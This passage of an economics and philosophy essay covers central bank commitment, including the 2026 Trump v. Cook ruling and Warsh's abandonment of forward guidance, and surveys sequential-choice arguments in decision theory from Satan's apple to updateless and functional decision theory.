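A central bank's commitments are also worth less if a president can replace the people who made them. McCallum raised this objection to contracts for central bankers, and US courts recently considered a dispute over the president's power to remove Federal Reserve governors. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On August 25, 2025, President Trump notified Governor Lisa Cook that he was removing her over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Cook denies the allegations and, according to *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (Khaleej Times, 2026), called them a pretext for punishing her views on interest rates.

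On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the restriction on removing governors, required a president to give a governor notice and a chance to respond, and allowed courts to review the president's decision. The Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook would be sufficient cause, but said the threshold is substantial and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. In another case that day, the Court struck down similar protections for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which leaves the Fed as the only exception so far to the president's power to remove senior executive officials at will.

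The ruling makes independence a stronger commitment device, because a president who wants a different interest rate now has to bring charges that will survive in court. The commitment is still revocable, since Congress could amend the law, and a president has other ways to apply pressure. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Powell over the cost of renovating Fed buildings, then dropped it after a Republican senator threatened to block the nomination of Powell's successor. Powell has apparently decided to stay on as a governor, which denies Trump another seat to fill.

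### A chair who declines to say what comes next

That successor, Kevin Warsh, took over in May 2026 and began to dismantle forward guidance. At his first meeting in June, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, removed it from its policy statement. Warsh also submitted no economic projections of his own, though he encouraged his colleagues to keep submitting theirs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). The Miami Herald (2026) reported that nine of them projected a rate increase by the end of the year. When a journalist asked Warsh what principles guide his response to events, he warned that his answer would be unsatisfactory and then talked about credibility.

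| Meeting ending | Decision on the federal funds rate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| June 17 | Hold at 3.5–3.75% | Unanimous |
| July 29 | Hold | 9–3, with three members preferring an increase |
| September 16 | Raise to 3.75–4% | 12–0 |
| October 28 | Hold | 10–2, with two members preferring an increase |

The September increase was the first since July 2023, according to Financial Express' *Fed hikes rates by 25 bps*. Cook was one of the October dissenters, according to the statement reprinted in Dow Jones Newswires' *DOKUMENTATION/Begleittext zum Beschluss der US-Notenbank* (2026). The president had tried to remove her as a governor, and she kept her seat because of the Court. She voted for higher rates while he was asking for lower ones.

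In his Jackson Hole speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) argued against forward guidance in normal times, though he accepted that it was essential in the 2008 crisis. He thinks a near-promise about interest rates takes away the Fed's freedom to make the right decision later. Any commitment does this, so the objection holds only if what the Fed learns in the meantime is worth more than the benefit of being predictable, as may well have been the case in 2021.

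Warsh's second argument concerns what he calls a hall of mirrors. The Fed studies market prices to learn what investors think about the economy, but it learns little if investors are mostly repeating its own forecast. Suppose traders on their own would expect interest rates of 5%, the Fed projects 4%, and traders give its projection three quarters of the weight. The market price then implies 4.25%, and the Fed may conclude that investors nearly agree with it. Warsh cites a model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002), in which people who want to act alike rely too heavily on a public announcement because they know everyone else has heard it. Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that announcements do harm in this model only under special conditions, and that people are better off with an announcement that is as accurate as their private information. Warsh also cites a 2026 Fed study by Eric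 Engstrom, which found some evidence that investors are too slow to move away from the Fed's earlier projections.

### Whether to state the reaction function

Many economists would accept less talk about the future path of rates if the Fed explained its reaction function, meaning how it would respond if inflation or employment turned out differently than expected. A reaction function is close to what decision theorists call a policy. Warsh declines to give a reaction function. In *Kevin Warsh's approach to Fed policy is deeply flawed*, Dudley (2026), a former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, accuses him of wanting to outsource monetary policy to financial markets. An opinion column in Mint argues that hiding the reaction function will make it harder for the Fed to bring inflation down.

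The hall of mirrors problem, in which the Fed looks to market prices that themselves reflect predictions of Fed policy, is a weak reason to keep the reaction function private. If the Fed said how it would respond to 3% inflation and to 4%, traders would still have to forecast inflation, and their forecasts would show up in prices. Those prices would also be easier to interpret, because when expected interest rates rose, the Fed could infer that investors had become more worried about inflation rather than changed their minds about how the Fed would respond to it.

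Warsh's better argument is that nobody knows enough to write the function down. The best-known candidate is the Taylor rule, which John Taylor published in 1993. It sets the interest rate at inflation plus 2, plus half of the amount by which inflation exceeds 2%, plus half of the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. With inflation of 3.2% and output at its sustainable level, the formula gives 5.8%. But the added 2 stands for the neutral rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, and economists can only estimate it. If the neutral rate is 1%, the formula gives 4.8%. Warsh said in September that estimates of the neutral rate have no operational effect on the Fed's decisions, according to *Strong economy, sticky inflation, geopolitical risks drove Fed rate hike* (News, 2026). Similar doubts had led Friedman to the opposite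 conclusion, that policymakers should follow a fixed rule.

A reaction function need not be a formula, though. Paulson, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes guidance as a conditional forecast of where the economy is likely to go and what policy would fit. She argues that when people understand how the Fed is likely to respond, it can ignore a temporary shock without losing credibility. She also agrees with Warsh that saying more isn't the same as being clear. Harker (2026) makes a narrower proposal in *The Fed Chair Picked a Side. The Committee Should Write It Down*. He thinks the Fed has already decided to put stable prices first when its two goals conflict, and that it should say so in writing.

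Warsh has stated part of a reaction function. At Jackson Hole he said that the Fed must be confident that underlying inflation is moving to 2% "clearly and at sufficient speed", and that otherwise it has work to do. He called this a commitment to a discipline, not to a decision. In September he announced that the committee had found the standard unmet and had therefore raised rates. In October he again said that inflation was too high, but the committee held rates steady while it waited for more information. The standard therefore indicates the direction of policy, but not when the Fed will act or by how much. Traders still anticipated the October decision fairly well. Shortly before the meeting they put the chance of an increase at only 20%, according to The Business Times' *US Treasuries slide as global stocks recovery clips haven rally*. They could also listen to the other committee members,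 who were still speaking publicly.

### Reading the bond market

Long-term interest rates rose sharply during Warsh's first months. Brettell (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh faces cruel summer as bond yields spike* that some Treasury bond yields had reached their highest levels since the financial crisis by late July. Warsh welcomed the increases. He said in the July *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (Federal Reserve, 2026) that some of the increases since the June meeting were among roughly the largest tenth in two decades, and that reduced guidance may have contributed. He thought investors were at last responding to the economy instead of to the Fed. The ten-year yield was 5.10% in mid-October.

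Critics can attribute the same numbers to uncertainty about the Fed, and the data don't settle the matter. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September report that yields on two- to ten-year bonds had risen by about 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) since July. The minutes attribute part of this rise to strong economic data and to investors expecting higher interest rates, partly because of the Fed's own communications. They also mention geopolitical tension, uncertainty about a Treasury program to buy back government debt, and heavy borrowing by companies building AI infrastructure. All of this happened within seven weeks, and we can't observe how yields would have moved if the Fed had kept its guidance.

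Observers disagree about the motive for the Jackson Hole speech. Most traders took it as a sign that the Fed would raise rates. Brooks (2026), in *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape*, thinks it was mainly an attempt to hold down long-term yields after Warsh had sounded too relaxed about inflation in July. The September rate increase fits the traders' reading better, although a Fed that wanted to reassure bondholders might also have raised rates.

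Long-run expected inflation is the most useful figure for judging commitment, because investors who doubted the 2% target should demand compensation for the risk of higher inflation. According to the September minutes, surveys and market prices both remained consistent with 2%, even though inflation had been above target for more than five years. This suggests that investors still believe in the target without having been told the path. It doesn't show that the quieter approach helped, since investors already believed in the target before Warsh arrived. He warned that such expectations tend to look durable until they give way.

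To measure the effect of dropping guidance, researchers could compare how far yields move after equal inflation surprises before and after June 2026, and check whether the Fed's decisions now surprise traders more often. They would have to separate the effects of the new approach from those of the war with Iran, which began before Warsh took office and has made energy prices less predictable.

The political pressure is easier to observe. Trump said Warsh should have voted against the September increase, and on December 3 he again called for lower rates after a phone call with Warsh (The Straits Times, *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him*, 2026). Earlier calls between them did not appear in the Fed's published calendars. Investors nevertheless expect the committee to raise rates again on December 9. Raising rates against the president's wishes is a sign of independence, but with inflation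 well above target, the committee would have good reason to do so even if it had never promised stable prices. Its commitment would face a harder test if inflation were close to 2%, people had already set their wages and prices expecting it to stay there, and a president wanted a boom before an election.

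## Arguments from sequences of choices, 2004 to 2024

A government can pass a law to protect its central bank's promises, but a person often has no such device. She may foresee that her later choices will leave her worse off, yet be unable to prevent them. Since 2004, philosophers have argued over whether such a loss counts against the decision theory she follows or shows only that she needed a way to bind herself.

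### Satan's apple

The debate began with a story in Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (drafted in 2003, published in *Mind* in 2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he soon finishes. She may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden.

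Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) assigned numerical values to the case. The first piece is half the apple and is worth ½ to Eve, the second is a quarter and is worth ¼, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Eating only the first ten pieces gives her about 0.999. Eating all of them gives her 1 but gets her expelled, for a total of −9.

When Satan offers the first piece, Eve reasons that one piece can't make the difference between a finite number and an infinite one. If she takes infinitely many others, she will lose the Garden anyway, and if she doesn't, one more does no harm. Either way, taking it leaves her better off by ½. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will have just as good a reason to take the next one. The trouble comes from the infinite number of choices, not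 from a change in her tastes, a prediction of her behavior, or anything unexpected she learns along the way.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Satan's argument fails if Eve must choose all her pieces at once. She then compares whole selections, and taking every piece is plainly worse than taking none. (She still has no best selection, because she can always add a piece to a finite one.) But if she chooses piece by piece, and is sure that no choice influences a later one, they accept that she is rationally required to get herself expelled. In their view, her inability to bind herself is not a failure of rationality.

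To make this easier to accept, they hand Eve's decisions to infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles. Each decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Advisor 37 can't affect the others' decisions, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Each advisor does the best he can for Eve, but their combined recommendations ruin her. An advisor who believed that the others thought like him could treat his own refusal as evidence that they were refusing too. Under EDT, this evidence would favor refusing, but the three philosophers are causal decision theorists and don't count it.

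The story also threatens a common style of argument. Philosophers often try to show that someone's preferences are irrational by describing a series of trades that she would accept one by one but that would leave her worse off. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that Eve is vulnerable to such a scheme even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

### The Binding Principle

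Meacham generalised this defence of Eve into the Binding Principle, according to which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The three philosophers who first offered the defence confirmed that this was their view.

Binding can mean that an agent has extra options that let her, at any point, pick a whole policy and go straight to the outcome it would have produced. It can also mean that she has the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Willpower wouldn't help Eve as long as she follows standard decision theory, because refusing a piece violates the theory even if she planned to refuse it. The principle therefore concerns external constraints, such as ropes and locks, rather than resolute choice.

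Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) end up poor in Newcomb's problem, but its defenders point out that followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) also end up poor in some games, such as the one with two transparent boxes. Meacham discusses another, which Arntzenius devised in 2008. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. EDT favors the Red Sox either way, because she will win $2 instead of $1 if she is going to win, and lose $1 instead of $2 if she is going to lose. A follower of EDT can therefore expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

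In both games, a follower of EDT would bind herself beforehand if she could, so under the Binding Principle neither game counts against EDT. The principle doesn't protect CDT in the same way. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its prediction before the player was born. She can't affect the prediction by binding herself, so if she follows CDT she takes both boxes and gets $1,000, however many ways she has of binding herself. The principle was meant to defend standard decision theory, but it strengthens the old objection that two-boxers end up with less money than one-boxers.

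Meacham doesn't use this to argue for EDT, because he rejects the principle. He compares it to a reply about a man who must spend tomorrow in Aleppo or Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, has already made an appointment in the city where it expects to find him. Under CDT, as soon as the man leans towards one city, he has a reason to prefer the other. Some defenders of CDT answer that he should toss a coin. But a man with a coin that Death can't predict is in a different situation, and his even chance of surviving doesn't show that CDT gives good advice to a man without one. Similarly, the fact that Eve would have been fine with a rope doesn't show that she got good advice without it.

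The excuse would work if no decision theory could have saved her without a rope. Meacham shows that one can. His cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the start. It ranks each policy s by

C(s) = Σ P₀(w : s) u₀(w),

where w is a way the world might turn out, u₀(w) is the agent's initial utility for it, and P₀(w : s) is its initial probability on the supposition that she follows s. This supposition can be evidential or causal, so the theory comes in two versions. The agent finds the policy with the highest value and does what it prescribes in her present situation. She needs no willpower, and she needn't have made any earlier resolution. Eve has no best policy, but the theory allows her to stop after a large finite number of pieces.

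The meaning of "initial" is less clear, since an adult has no special reason to defer to her first opinions as a child. Meacham prefers to use the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also admits that the theory gives some odd advice. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at a bar if she stayed sober, but will probably drink if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, while sophisticated choice would keep her at home. This is a serious problem for the theory. Many of the Philippine savers who defaulted on their contracts had also planned on having more self-control than they did.

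### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) argued against CDT with much shorter sequences. In Newcomb insurance, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing what is inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

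| Player's two choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bets it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bets it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

She should bet on the predictor if she is more than 75% sure that it was right, and she is almost certain. She can foresee that she will make this bet when she chooses between the boxes. Because the transparent box is empty, the number of boxes she takes matters only through its effect on the bet. Under CDT, she should take one box if she thinks the predictor expected one, for $125 instead of $25, and two if she thinks it expected two, for $25 instead of −$75. Either way, she bets on the predictor. But whatever it predicted, taking two boxes and betting against it pays $50 more than taking one and betting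 on it, and taking one box and betting against it pays $50 more than taking two and betting on it.

The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem assumes that nobody should choose an act if she knows that a particular alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts. Since causal decision theory leads to sequences that violate the principle, he concludes that the theory's defenders have no good reason to rely on it for single acts either.

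In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz replies that the principle makes sense only for things the agent controls. She doesn't yet control the bet when she chooses boxes, and she no longer controls the boxes when she bets. Similarly, two players who both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could bring that about alone.

The average payoffs support Schwarz. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box and betting on the predictor is worth $123, while the alternative that supposedly improves on it is worth −$23. Newcomb insurance therefore doesn't show that CDT costs people money. Under the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the player takes one box and bets on the predictor, as a follower of EDT would.

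It does show that CDT's advice can depend on whether she makes her two choices together or one after the other, even though she learns nothing in between. If she had to pick a row of the table as a single act, no row would be stable, because leaning towards any row would give her a reason to prefer another. Schwarz accepts this result because he thinks an agent should treat her own later acts like someone else's.

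Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, made the stronger claim that some sequences of choices lead followers of CDT to a guaranteed loss. He blamed the idea that an agent has a special perspective on the acts she is considering that allows her to ignore evidence any observer can see.

### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a simple example of such a loss. A seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both know her predictions are right 75% of the time. The table shows the buyer's profit.

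| | Seller expected box 1 | Seller expected box 2 | Seller expected no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys has a 75% chance of being empty, so it is worth 0.25 × $3, or $0.75, and he loses $0.25 on average. A follower of EDT therefore does not buy a box.

A follower of CDT treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or nothing. Then box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it, expecting to gain at least $0.50. Once he has paid, he infers from his own choice that the box is probably empty, and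 he agrees with the seller that he has made a bad deal.

Lewis's reply to one-boxers, that the riches were never available to rational players, doesn't help here. This buyer could have kept his dollar.

In the two-day version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets the buyer pay $0.20 to cancel Tuesday's offer. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if she offers the boxes. On Monday he forecasts the result of that purchase as any observer would and expects it to cost him $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He has lost money for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

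This differs from the time inconsistency in Newcomb's problem, where the agent loses her influence over the prediction at a particular moment. As Oesterheld and Conitzer stress, no such loss occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction before either choice, and the buyer learns nothing new about it. He disagrees with himself only because CDT treats the act he is now choosing differently from his past and future acts.

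The Binding Principle excuses only part of this. If the buyer could bind himself on Monday, he would have no reason to pay the $0.20. But he would then apply Tuesday's reasoning a day early and bind himself to buying a box, at an average loss of $0.25, which is more than he would lose if he couldn't bind himself. To avoid any loss, he would have to bind himself before Sunday.

The seller needs only a slight advantage, so her scheme can work even if, as a defender of CDT might object, a rational buyer is hard to predict. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still values at least one of them at $1.05 or more, while any box he buys is worth 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. He could try to choose by tossing a coin that she can't predict, but if she can see him toss it, she can arrange to empty both boxes when he does, and then CDT will tell him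 not to toss it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but it is less damaging to two-boxing in general. They describe a cautious buyer who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set that is worst for it. One set makes box 1 probably empty and another makes box 2 probably empty, so he refuses both. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more under every set. A two-boxer can therefore avoid buying a box, but she has to give up the standard assumption that an agent has a single probability for each possibility.

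### What counts as the same decision

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, defends a causal theory against a similar scheme. A player may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. If the predictor expected her to take A, it put $100 in B and a bill for $100 in C. If it expected B, the $100 is in C and the bill is in A. If it expected C, the $100 is in A and the bill is in B. The predictor is right 80% of the time and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time. Whichever box she takes, her average payoff is $0.

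Suppose she asks an assistant to fetch A. The assistant rules out C and offers to bring B instead for $60. Whether she ends up with A or B, the predictor probably expected it, and in either case B is worth $70 more than A. Under CDT, she should therefore pay. If she had first asked for B, she would have paid to switch to C, and from C she would have paid to switch to A. On average she loses $60, and she could have had the same box for free by asking for it at the start and refusing to switch.

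A is a bad choice when only A and B are available, yet it may be acceptable when C is available too. This seems to violate the basic principle that an extra option shouldn't make a bad choice acceptable. Gallow replies that the principle applies only if the smaller decision is part of the larger one. Here it isn't, because adding C creates a cycle in which B is better than A, C is better than B and A is better than C. The player then has a new reason to favor A over B, since A beats something that beats B. Similarly, a guest at her boss's house might choose soda over beer, but beer over soda once the boss also offers whiskey, because the whiskey changes the impression beer makes.

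The reply removes the apparent inconsistency but not the loss, as Gallow acknowledges. For the $60, Gallow repeats the defence given for Eve, that a person who can't bind her later selves is like a village whose members each act rationally but together ruin the common land by grazing too many cattle. This comparison assumes that a person's successive choices are as separate as those of different villagers. Anyone who thinks that an earlier plan can give a person a reason to act will reject the comparison, and Gallow notes that followers of either CDT or EDT could take that view.

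### A game in which EDT does worse

EDT also has problems when choices come in sequence. Gallow imagines a follower of EDT playing a version of Newcomb's problem on behalf of an orphan named Oliver. Before learning what the boxes contain, she values taking one at $90 for Oliver and taking the other at only $20. If he told her the contents, she would take the second box. She would therefore give up as much as $70 of his money to avoid being told.

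*Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) describes a game in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of some causal theories. Before a fair coin is tossed, a demon predicts the player's whole policy, almost without error. The player sees how the coin lands and then says "up" or "down". The demon hears her but can't see the coin, and tries to guess how it landed. The table shows the player's payoffs.

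| Coin and player's choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, she should say "up". After tails, a follower of EDT reasons that if she says "up", the demon almost certainly predicted that she would say "up" after either result. The demon then learns nothing from her answer and guesses at random, which gives her 34 on average. If she says "down", the demon almost certainly predicted that too, so it guesses tails and she gets 44. She therefore says "down", and her policy gives her 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

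A player who always says "up" keeps the demon uncertain and averages 127, mostly because of the 400 payoff. Gallow's causal theory gives this result. After tails, the player following it adds up what each answer would pay under the two possible predictions. "Up" pays 34 or 40 and "down" pays 22 or 44, so "up" has the higher total, 74 to 66. Other causal theories agree with EDT, so the example doesn't favor CDT as a whole.

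Before the toss, a follower of EDT would pay up to 85 to bind herself to always saying "up". Once she has seen tails, she can no longer get the 400, so it stops affecting her choice. Learning the result of the toss causes this time inconsistency.

Gallow's theory does well here only by luck. If the 400 were 50, always saying "up" would be worth 39.5, less than the 42 that EDT yields, but a follower of Gallow's theory would still say "up". Neither theory takes that number into account after tails. Weatherson concludes that followers of EDT can't consistently use their greater wealth in Newcomb's problem as an argument. That argument concerns which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, and on both theories an agent should ignore that question when she acts. He leaves open whether the argument can support a theory that takes the question into account.

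### Judging theories by their success

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, wants to make that question central. A researcher testing a drug varies the treatment, controls for everything else and records how patients do. A decision theorist can run similar thought experiments, but has to decide what to vary. If she varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, a player who takes both of Newcomb's boxes earns $1,000 more than one who takes a single box, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If she varies the theory that the player follows and lets the prediction respond to it, players whose theories recommend one box earn about $1 million and the others about $1,000. Greene thinks the second experiment measures rationality, since it would be strange if being rational were a handicap.

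This test doesn't favor every act that would be good news. Suppose a medical condition makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Adopting a theory that forbids smoking wouldn't change whether a person has the condition, so she would give up the pleasure of smoking and gain nothing. The test also excludes rewards and punishments for holding a theory as such. If a demon killed everyone who believed in CDT, that wouldn't be evidence against CDT, just as a drug doesn't fail a trial because somebody poisoned the patients who took it. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the predictor rewards a predicted act, whatever reasoning led to it.

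Greene finds that existing theories do poorly on this test. Resolute choice helps only a player who knew about the game early enough to make a resolution. Under the causal version of cohesive decision theory, the right choice depends on the probability, judged without any evidence, that the prediction has not yet been made. With Newcomb's usual sums and a nearly perfect predictor, the theory recommends taking one box only if that probability is above 0.001, and it is hard to see how anyone could work it out.

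The test also has limits. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem, so a ranking will depend on which problems the theorist includes. And if the being made its prediction before the player was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene says that such a case tests the process that produced her, not her own rationality. Under the Binding Principle, the complaint against CDT still applies in this same case. A two-boxer can fairly ask why people who reject her reason for caring about the date of the prediction should give that date so much weight.

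### Is Newcomb's problem only about time consistency?

Some economists regard Newcomb's problem as an ordinary case of time inconsistency that needs no new decision theory. This view assumes that causal decision theory (CDT) is right about what to do at the moment of choice, because only CDT's recommendation changes once the predictor has made its prediction.

The Adversarial Offer is harder to fit into this account. In its one-day version, the buyer makes a single choice and loses money on average, with no earlier plan to abandon. In the two-day version, even if he bound himself to a plan on Monday, he would plan to buy a box. An economist could answer that he should have bound himself before the seller made the prediction, but this leaves open what he should do on Tuesday if he didn't. A player also never had a chance to bind herself if the prediction about her was made before she was born.

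It can also be unclear which earlier moment's policy an agent should follow. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider modifying CDT so that an agent follows the policy she would have committed to before the first decision in a problem. Under this rule, a trivial earlier choice can change what she does. Suppose the being scans her brain on Friday and she faces the boxes on Saturday. She takes both boxes if that is her first decision, but only one if she also had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, because on Thursday she could still have influenced the scan.

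Cohesive decision theory evaluates every act from the same fixed standpoint, so it never recommends abandoning the best policy when there is one. It is therefore a counterexample to a bolder form of the economists' claim, that no decision theory could rule out time inconsistency in every situation. But its recommendations are sometimes bad, as in the case of the alcoholic. Whether an agent should act from such a standpoint is a question about rational choice, and economists face it themselves when they consider Woodford's timeless perspective.

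## Choosing the policy instead of the act, 2009 to 2026

Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, asked what decision rule a programmer should give an artificial agent. In doing so they developed an idea similar to Meacham's cohesive decision theory. Their agent follows the policy that would have looked best to it before it had its present information. They call this updateless because new information never changes the probabilities the agent uses to compare policies. New information can still change what the agent does, since a policy may prescribe different acts for different observations.

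### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced on March 19, 2009, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000 only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains these rules and asks for the $100.

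With a perfect predictor, the two policies have these results.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the predictor is right with probability p, paying is the better policy when (2p − 1) × 10,000 > 100, or p > 0.505. This is the same condition as in the Friday bonus case, because the coin flip halves both the expected benefit and the expected cost.

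A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) refuses because paying can't cause the coin to have landed heads. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) also refuses, even though she takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. She has seen the coin land tails, so heads has a probability of zero whether she pays or not. Paying would be good evidence that she would have received $10,000 after heads, but she can no longer receive it, so she compares losing $100 with losing nothing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of either theory would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. At that point, either would give up as much as $4,950 to bind herself, provided the predictor had not yet made his prediction.

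Paying in the mugging is harder to defend than paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the traveler has already been rescued, whereas the person who hands over $100 has received nothing and never will. Gauthier's rule therefore requires payment in the hitchhiker case but not in the mugging, while an updateless agent pays in both.

### Dai's procedure

Wei Dai published the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) in August 2009. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI, which receives an input (everything it remembers and perceives) and must return an output. It works as follows:

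1. The algorithm starts with a list of programs that might describe the world, and with preferences over how those programs run.
2. It receives its input.
3. For each output it could return, it estimates how the programs would run if it returned that output for that input. It includes the effects on anything that contains the same algorithm or a logically equivalent one, such as a predictor's model of it.
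4. It calculates the expected utility of each output, without first discarding the programs or branches that its input seems to rule out.
5. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

In the mugging, the input is "tails". If the algorithm returns "pay" for that input, it loses $100 in the tails branch and gains $10,000 in the heads branch, where the predictor works out what it would have returned for "tails". Both branches keep their original weight of one half, so the algorithm returns "pay". *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the agent's decision as logically affecting both branches.

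Dai used another example to show that the procedure doesn't ignore ordinary evidence. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn holding five red and five white balls. The agent must state the probability that each ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. The procedure contains no instruction to update after the first ball, but if that ball is red, the policy with the best score is to answer 4/9 for the second, just as ordinary updating would. Updateless choice and ordinary updating lead to different choices only when what the agent does in one branch affects its payoff in another.

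The original procedure chose an output only for the input it had received, which can go wrong when copies of an agent need to coordinate. Suppose two copies learn that they are number 1 and number 2, and win $10 if they press different buttons. Copy 1 can't tell which button is better until it knows what copy 2 will do, and copy 2 has the same problem. In 2010 Dai proposed choosing the whole policy first. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected version as

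EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where f is a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, E is a way the world's programs might run, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f, and U(E) is the utility of E. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest value before considering its input X, and then returns f*(X). Both copies make the same calculation and settle on the same mapping, for example "1 presses the left button and 2 presses the right", and they win.

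### Functional decision theory

Dai relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to work out what depends on an agent's output. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, tried to make this step more explicit. Their theory, FDT, treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function. Two calculators both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of an agent will tend to get the same answer as the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence.

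In their formula, the agent chooses the act a that maximizes

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

V is the utility she receives, P gives her probabilities, x is what she has observed, and G is a graph showing what depends on what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do operator sets one item in the graph by hand and changes only what depends on it. A follower of CDT sets her physical act. A follower of FDT sets the output of her decision procedure for the observation x, so the predictor's forecast changes along with her act. In Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy, the FDT follower compares an expected $990,000 for taking one box with $11,000 for taking two.

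She gets the same two figures to within $10 when both boxes are transparent and she can see the million. She uses what she sees to determine which output to set, but she still counts the branch in which the box is empty. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box.

FDT does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, the gene doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so changing the output of an agent's decision procedure leaves her risk of cancer unchanged. Under FDT, she smokes if she enjoys it. Yudkowsky and Soares also use a case from a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, writes to her asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only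 if there are no termites and he predicts that she will pay, or if there are termites and he predicts that she won't. Once the letter arrives, paying is strong evidence that the house is sound, so under EDT she pays. But a policy of paying doesn't prevent termites. It only means that the letter comes when the house is sound, and she loses $1,000 each time, so under FDT she refuses.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
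|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Both boxes transparent, million visible | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box |
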